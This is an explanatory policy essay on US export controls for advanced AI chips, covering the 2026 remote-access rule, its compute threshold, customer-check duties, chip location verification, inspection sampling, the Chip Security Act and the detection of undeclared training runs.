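In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to US controls on sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in neighbouring countries, and data centres opened there to serve them.

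The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the *remote-access rule*, is meant to stop this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, unless the supplier reports the shipments and the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

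The data-centre provisions are in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

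Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 800 of them to a company in Singapore whose parent is headquartered in Shanghai. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the Singapore company would have access to a total TPP of about 12.7 million. The exporter would need a licence, even though the chips are going to an ally and the customer is in a third country. If the customer rented only 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million and § 744.24 would not apply.

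The rule adds up access across *linked data centres*, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by putting 400 chips in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka if the two sites work together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

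The total may also combine several customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau counts the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre. If this reading is correct, ten small Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would push their provider over the threshold, although none of them could train a large model.

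However, the rule does not appear to add up one customer's rentals from unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres, and none of the data centres would need a licence. The company could not easily train a single model on all 2,100 chips, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. But it could easily run a finished model on them, because separate copies can answer separate users.

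The section covers access provided for a restricted company as well as to it. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), this includes using rented chips to train or supply models for such a company. A developer in Singapore with no Chinese owners could therefore fall under the rule by training a custom model for a client in Shanghai.

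The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify and report such a customer.

### What can 758 chips do?

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low compared with the size of a frontier training run. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a cluster just above the threshold would take more than a year to reach the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP:

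12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. No developer would try to compete with the leading laboratories this way, so the rule must be meant to do more than stop the largest training runs.

A cluster of 758 H100s could train a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of a larger model's output in about 69 days. It could also run about 20 copies of a large finished model, if each copy needs three dozen chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by saying that both training and running advanced models are dangerous, because the models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The low threshold fits that purpose because a company can use a model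 on a large scale without training it first.

The rule also appears stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration scrapped. The earlier rule, which was never enforced, let a buyer in many countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. WilmerHale therefore expects the new threshold to affect more companies. The comparison is loose because the old figure counted all the chips shipped to a buyer, while the new one counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use.

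TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not account for how long a rental lasts. A provider needs a licence to rent 10,000 H100s to a company for a week, which is enough time to perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of peak speed. It does not need one to rent 700 H100s to a company for three years, even though that customer can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many. Under Egan and Heim's running count, the second customer would rank above the first.

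A practical reason for using speed is that an exporter has to decide whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips. At that point it can find out how many chips the customer will rent, but not for how long. A provider could keep a running count afterwards, but the bureau would then have to rely on companies worldwide to keep and submit honest records.

### What must the chip supplier know?

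The exporter is often a server manufacturer that has never dealt with the data centre's customers, so the rule requires it to ask about them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether persons from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers.

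"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to investigate. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. WilmerHale read the rule more strictly, as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation. Under either reading, a supplier that ships the chips without resolving the red flag takes a serious legal risk, so most suppliers will probably refuse to ship.

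This arrangement gives the US government some control over companies it could not easily inspect. A Japanese data centre operator may have no office in the United States and may not want to answer the bureau's questions. But it needs chips, and a careful supplier won't sell them unless the operator shows how it checks its customers. The bureau can also write to a company to say that a particular export needs a licence, which prevents any dispute about what the company knew.

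### What if the customer changes later?

A data centre might import chips to serve a Japanese university, then get a higher offer from a Chinese company two years later. Under the rule, switching to the Chinese company counts as a transfer within the country, so the data centre needs a licence before it can exceed the threshold. The licence requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at the time, even if they bought them second-hand. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement.

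Two common exemptions from US export law are also unavailable. The regulations normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company that knows about the restricted use cannot rely on this exemption, even if the American chip is mounted in a foreign server. The licence exceptions that cover many other exports do not apply unless the bureau says so. The bureau will review each licence application on its merits, with no stated presumption for or against approval.

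Data centres that already served these companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that has to replace its chips every few years. But WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would protect them from. The rule also leaves "significant" computing power undefined here, although the bureau probably means the same 12 million TPP.

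The rule makes one exception, for *commercial recommender systems*, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. A data centre may provide any amount of compute for these systems if the exporter files a report with the bureau. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations and must not generate new content.

The exception spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it is hard to check. A recommender system can run on the same chips as a chatbot, and a customer with several thousand chips could use some for other purposes at night. The data centre's operator would have to detect this from the pattern of use or take the customer's word. Egan and Heim had already observed that a provider can easily collect a statement of purpose but will find it difficult to verify.

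### Can the bureau regulate a service?

For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The customer sends in a job and receives the results, while the chip stays where it is.

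The bureau now describes the new rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips in any country, and the bureau believes a company that rents the same chips gets much the same benefit. The rule also formally regulates hardware, because it requires a licence to export a chip for a certain use. Export law has long restricted goods according to how the buyer will use them.

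That argument is quite strong for chips that have not yet left the factory. It is weaker for chips already installed abroad, because they don't move and the only new event is a rental contract. To cover these chips, the bureau has to call the rental a "transfer", which is close to regulating the service itself. The argument looks weakest for the 90-day requirement, since the services it covers began before the rule existed.

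Critics can also cite the bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the 2018 export control law to cover remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when the rule came out. Critics can fairly ask why the bureau wanted Congress to grant this power if it already had it. But agencies sometimes seek a clear statute to avoid litigation over powers they believe they have, so supporting the bill does not settle whether the bureau had the power. If Congress passed the bill, the objection would mostly no longer apply to future rentals.

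Government departments seem to have disagreed about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. An agency does not usually say that others wrote its regulations, and WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign of such a disagreement.

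### Were some past rentals already illegal?

The bureau also claims that some rentals broke the law before the new rule existed. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It now says this covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. The bureau says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

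The old rule depended on the customer's share of a data centre's compute, while the new threshold depends on the amount rented, so the two can give opposite results. If a Chinese company rented 300 H100s in a data centre with 500, it used 60% of the compute. The bureau would say that the export needed a licence in 2023, although 300 chips are far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. If the company rented 900 H100s in a data centre with 2,000, it used 45%. The old rule would not have applied on the basis of share, but the new one does.

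The bureau's case is reasonable in the extreme case where an operator buys chips for a data centre that a single Chinese company has agreed to fill, since the operator has in a sense bought them for that company. But the 2023 rule did not expressly say that "for" included renting, and the 2009 opinion suggested that it did not. A company that read both could easily have concluded that it was free to rent out its chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says Chinese companies could rent such capacity abroad under the earlier controls, and Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable".

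If these companies answer the request for voluntary disclosure, they may be admitting to conduct that a court would have found lawful, but if they stay silent, the bureau may hold that against them when they next apply for a licence.

### Privacy and sovereignty

Customer checks raise less of a privacy problem than monitoring what people type into a chatbot, because the provider needs only identities, chip-hours and the layout of the cluster. Egan and Heim's scheme would still work with the "confidential" computing some cloud companies sell, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Problems arise when the government wants to know what the customer is doing, as with the 2024 proposal, which would have required information about models and security weaknesses that developers regard as trade secrets.

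The remote-access rule creates a similar but smaller problem. A data centre must share enough about its customer checks to satisfy its chip supplier, a private company that may do business with the same customers or their competitors. The supplier would probably only need to know whether a customer has Chinese owners, but the data centre might have to reveal a good deal about the customer's corporate structure to prove that the customer has none.

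Foreign governments have a more basic objection. Allison and Triolo cite a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans for cloud checks threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". France had already reacted angrily to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that made it easier for American courts to obtain data held on servers abroad. Under the 2024 proposal, the US government could have ordered a cloud company to cut off a foreign AI developer without telling the developer's government why.

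Defenders of the proposal could reply that the training reports would have covered only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models, and that many of these companies had already promised to share such information voluntarily. This addresses the complaint about paperwork but not the one about sovereignty. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would then only confirm that a customer had made a report. The plan depends on an agreement among governments, which Allison and Triolo did not expect China to join easily.

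The remote-access rule goes further than the 2024 proposal because it applies to foreign companies that serve other foreign companies outside the United States. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. A seller of sensitive equipment can reasonably attach conditions to its use, and buyers of American chips have long accepted some. But many of these buyers built their data centres before this condition existed and have few other places to buy chips of the same quality.

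Egan and Heim's argument for renting over selling also applies here. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to consider sales of H200-class chips to China, case by case. A provider in Japan can cut off a Chinese customer the same day, but the US government cannot switch off a chip once it is in China. If the new rule led Chinese companies to buy chips they would otherwise have rented, the United States would have less control over them. The bureau could avoid this by approving rentals more readily than sales, but the rule does not commit it to do so.

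### Resellers and shell companies

All these rules depend on someone identifying the actual customer. A data centre operator may rent chips to a reseller, which rents them to a start-up, which trains a model for a client. The operator can see that the chips are in use and knows the reseller's name. The reseller knows the start-up, but perhaps only the start-up knows the client.

The remote-access rule covers indirect access. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. But the licence requirement depends on the supplier's knowledge. A supplier that asks the right questions but receives convincing false answers probably doesn't need a licence, even though the wrong customer gets the computing power.

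Ownership can be hard to establish even when customers are truthful. Under the 25% test that Egan and Heim adopt, none of five investors with 20% each would count as a beneficial owner unless they had substantial control in some other way. The remote-access rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so a start-up in Singapore with a large Chinese minority shareholder may fall outside it. The supplier's checks should reveal the shareholder, but the supplier then has to decide whether a minority stake amounts to control. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have frustrated the US Treasury even in banking, where identity checks are much older.

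A customer can also split its work, as money launderers split deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold above which American banks must report cash transactions. This practice, called *structuring*, is now a crime in banking. A company renting computing power could pose as several customers of the same provider. Cloud companies already look for this, since people do the same to get around terms of service. They are less likely to notice a customer who spreads its work over several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch such customers, but US antitrust law may restrict exchanges between competitors. A government office that received reports from every provider could add up each customer's total, which is one advantage of reporting over private checks.

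Thorough checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They expected compute checks to cost much less because the checks would involve only a few large providers and a small number of customers. That was plausible for a GPT-4-level threshold. With a threshold of 758 H100s and a duty that extends to suppliers and data centres worldwide, many smaller companies, including some that have never needed a compliance department, will also have to do the checks.

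Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, and customers found more inventive ways to avoid being reported.

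## How do governments find out where AI chips are?

Limits on who may buy or rent an advanced chip are hard to enforce unless officials know where the chip is. They usually know where an exporter first sent it, but often lose track of it afterwards. Bloomberg reporters found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, in a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

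*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the diversion of chips to China as beyond dispute but its volume as unknown. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced routes into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian shipping.

### Licences and end-user statements

A company that applies for an export licence tells the Bureau of Industry and Security what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. The buyer may add an *end-user statement*, a signed promise about who will use the goods and where. This paperwork is only slightly intrusive for the buyer, and officials receive it while they can still stop the sale.

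The remote-access rule of November 2026 extended the licence requirement to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA reported that the bureau believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Because of the exception for US-headquartered companies, the requirement mainly affects local operators and other foreign companies.

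Anti-smuggling checks also burden honest buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts complains that Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He supports safeguards against smuggling but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

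Officials cannot tell from a licence application alone whether a buyer is lying, but they can compare it with other records. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests that exporters compare a buyer's declared use with company records and other public information. An exporter who did this would at least ask why a drug company wanted thousands of AI chips, though the company might have a good reason.

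After chips arrive, governments can rely on the paperwork only as far as they can check it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes this point about licensed sales of H200s to China, where American officials have little leverage. It cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but an inspector would still have to find any chips it had already delivered.

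### Reports after the first sale

A chip may change hands several times during its working life. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the bureau use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or gets a new owner. Officials could combine these notices in a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location.

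Smugglers would not send in notices, but a register would make the missing notices easier to detect. If an inspector found a chip with someone other than its registered owner, or if the registered owner could not produce it, the bureau would know whom to question. At present, it would first have to reconstruct the chain of sales from the records of several companies, some outside American jurisdiction and some perhaps already dissolved.

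### How many chips must an inspector check?

Inspectors can establish which chips are in a data centre by going in and reading the serial numbers. Avellar considers such visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the entire bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects the bureau would still be short of resources. Private auditors could take on some of the work, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

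Video inspections cost less than on-site ones. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera from rack to rack, but a dishonest owner could stage the scene or fake the video feed with AI.

Inspectors can also save money by sampling. Suppose that a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and that an inspector picks *n* chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding the chip in place, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

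1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 300 chips works about as well for a fleet of three million as for one of 30,000.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
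|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

Even 1% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than the 758 that reach the remote-access rule's threshold. An inspector would have to check about 394 of the 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 758 were missing.

The formula also assumes that inspectors sample chips from the whole fleet. This could mean visiting dozens of sites to check a few chips at each, so inspectors would probably prefer to check many chips at a few sites. That plan works badly if all the missing chips come from one site. With a hundred data centres, inspectors who visit ten have only a 10% chance of visiting the one with missing chips, however many chips they check at each.

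Owners must not know too far ahead when inspectors will come, since they could borrow chips to fill empty racks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert in law, criticises a pending US bill for mentioning only "periodic" audits. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The criticism seems right, although inspectors with a reliable list of serial numbers would also have a good chance of catching borrowed chips.

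A gap between the records and the chips at a site is a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent explanation. The owner may have returned a broken chip or moved a working one to another permitted site without updating the records.

### What can a register of data centres show?

Inspectors need to know which data centres have the chips before they can draw a sample. Malaysia, one of the main suspected smuggling routes, lacks this information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked the United States for a list of importers.

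Malaysia has controlled the export of American AI chips since 2025, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But customs officers will struggle to notice chips leaving the country if they do not know which ones came in. On 12 November, Johari said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them. In a later interview, he said he had not yet seen documents proving this. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that investigators would check shipping manifests and customs declarations.

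Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The chip disclosure will cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

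Some operators may know little about who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings. A *colocation* company, for example, rents out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. The Straits Times also cites Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who said that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A law could override those agreements, but the government would then have to protect the commercial secrets it collected.

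Electricity figures provide a rough check on the declared number of chips. If a company says it has installed 8,000 H100s but draws only one megawatt, most of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else. Malaysia plans to charge operators for power they reserve but don't use, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty building as cover for smuggling.

The check is too rough to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000 watts, and that neither always draws its full rated power. Ten megawatts would supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s if nothing else in the building used power. Complete eight-chip H100 systems draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the same power would supply only about 7,800 H100s, and fewer once cooling is included. An operator could be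 missing several hundred chips without its electricity bill looking unusual.

The United States may also begin to collect data on individual facilities, though for environmental reasons. H.R. 9183, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report the centres' environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information. It could fine an operator whose report was six months late, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that the bill sets no amount. Senator Ed Markey introduced a companion bill, S. 4727, the next day. Neither bill has become law.

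Such reports would give officials a public list of the largest American sites but would be a poor tool against smuggling. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 39,000 H100s in standard systems, while a cluster of 758 needs about one megawatt. The bill also does not require chip counts, and most suspected diversion takes place abroad.

### Timing a signal from the chip

*Location verification* means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Inspectors can do this in person, but a chip can also provide evidence of its own position. GPS is a poor choice for this, because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have therefore concentrated on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, or *ping*:

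1. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time.
4. The server halves the delay and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

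Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

10 ms ÷ 2 = 5 ms each way

At the speed of light in a vacuum: 0.005 s × 300,000 km/s = 1,500 km

At the speed of light in optical fibre: 0.005 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

Most internet traffic travels through fibre, so 1,000 km is the more realistic limit. A cautious official would use 1,500 km, because a smuggler might send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre.

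Both figures are maximum distances, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign the number. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the fibre estimate. The server can remove some of the error by repeating the test and keeping the shortest delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by slowing its replies, but cannot make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

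Timing a chip's replies is useful against smuggling because a fast reply rules out distant locations. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shanghai. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds doesn't show whether the chip is in Shanghai, because a slow network in Malaysia could cause the same delay.

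A 10-millisecond reply would be much less useful if the landmark server were in Taipei, because Shanghai is only about 700 km away. The reply would have to arrive in less than about 4.6 milliseconds to rule Shanghai out. Officials can also use several landmark servers to narrow down the chip's location, since it must lie within the maximum distance from each one.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as far less precise than GPS but harder to fake and precise enough for export controls. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back through fibre, so this accuracy requires a landmark server close to the data centre.

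### What the delay cannot show

Even at its best, a ping cannot reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city, and it does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location test, so the remote-access rule depends on customer checks.

Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to location checks. Avellar regards this as an important gap, because smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method helps only with shipments that officials already suspect.

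The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and load it onto another device near the landmark server. The device would then answer promptly from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by characteristics of their hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a working system would have to recognise each chip among hundreds of thousands.

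### What CSET recommends

CSET compared the available methods by whether officials can verify the results, how accurate and tamper-resistant each method is, and how easily it can be repeated. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for checking. It recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

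The report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates may differ because officials also need people to investigate when a chip stops responding. A company with 50,000 chips could produce many false alarms. In a companion analysis, CSET nevertheless found pings more cost-effective than inspections.

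CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a test period, after which the bureau could require the ones that worked best. A single organisation should remain responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales. CSET also recommends that an independent body certified by the bureau run the servers, because a chipmaker that ran them might have to report its own customers, which would be a conflict of interest.

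CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the debate has paid too little attention to their weaknesses. That seems fair, since extracting keys from thousands of chips and running decoy devices for years is much harder than forging a shipping document.

### Nvidia's location requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. By Nvidia's count, the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Customers can use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

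Fleet Intelligence runs a program on the customer's servers that sends operating data to Nvidia. On newer chips it also uses *attestation*, a signed statement from the chip that confirms its identity and configuration. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The software therefore provides weaker evidence about many chips that customers already own.

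Attestation alone does not prove location, because a chip can prove its identity from anywhere. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. According to Voltgrid News, it also has not announced a start date or what will happen to customers who refuse. The threat of losing future supplies would probably persuade most legitimate cloud companies to accept audits, but it would do little to stop a shell company that planned to buy once, ship the chips to China and disappear.

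### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a *chip security mechanism* for advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping system or periodic audits at the buyer's site.

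Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. Requiring reports of failed checks is sensible because a smuggler's easiest way to avoid a location check is to disconnect the chip.

The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory and criticises the deadlines. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirement instead of a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passed, because the department would have two years to study them and two more to impose them.

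Nvidia has said that it wants no "kill switches" in its chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill of that name, claims that the bill explicitly forbids them. But according to the sentence it quotes, the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or *geofencing*, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A company could apparently still add one voluntarily.

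The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

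Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but the association's objection is weak even without it. The committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and an ordinary audit would meet that requirement. The objection is stronger against a compulsory ping system, which nobody has yet shown to work on a large scale against determined smugglers.

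As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to include both the bill and the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China and remote access by Chinese companies. Her sources said the texts had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final version or voted on it.

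Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. A smuggled chip might then be useless, but the US government would also gain a way to shut down legitimate data centres in other countries.

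## Can an undeclared training run be detected?

A location check can confirm that 20,000 chips are in Malaysia, but not whether they are training a model. A compute provider that owns the chips could probably recognise a very large training job, because it controls the machines and keeps detailed records of their use. An inspector has a much harder task when a company trains models in its own data centre, because the company controls both the machines and the records.

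In both cases the monitor relies on *workload classification*, working out what a cluster is doing from outside signals, without reading code or data. Training and inference leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks at a fairly constant load and exchange data in regular patterns. Chips that serve a chatbot usually work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with the number of people using it.

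### What a provider's records show

Providers record how many chips each customer reserves, for how long, and how the machines are connected. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often also record power draw and network traffic, to understand customers' jobs and improve the service. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

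The simplest test uses the reservation alone. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s with fast links between them for 60 days probably plans to train something large. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, enough to cross the EU threshold but not the American one.

Customers can hardly falsify billed chip-hours, since the provider writes the bill, but chip-hours alone do not show whether the chips were used for training or inference. A provider can learn more from measurements taken on the machines, such as the number of operations each chip performed. This total is still only an upper limit on the compute used for a training run, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to the run.

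Traffic between machines shows which ones are working on the same job. Internet traffic helps distinguish training from running a chatbot, because a training run needs little of it, while a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers. Large scientific simulations can look similar to training, since they also keep many linked machines busy for long periods.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used technical data from individual machines to recognise AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They doubt that these results would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers who tested the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers vary more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

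Under their proposed procedure, a provider would therefore start by listing the hardware configurations that could train a leading model at a reasonable cost, which excludes the vast majority of jobs. It would then ask the customers who rent those configurations to declare what they intend to run, compare each declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate the doubtful cases.

### Readings from inside the chip

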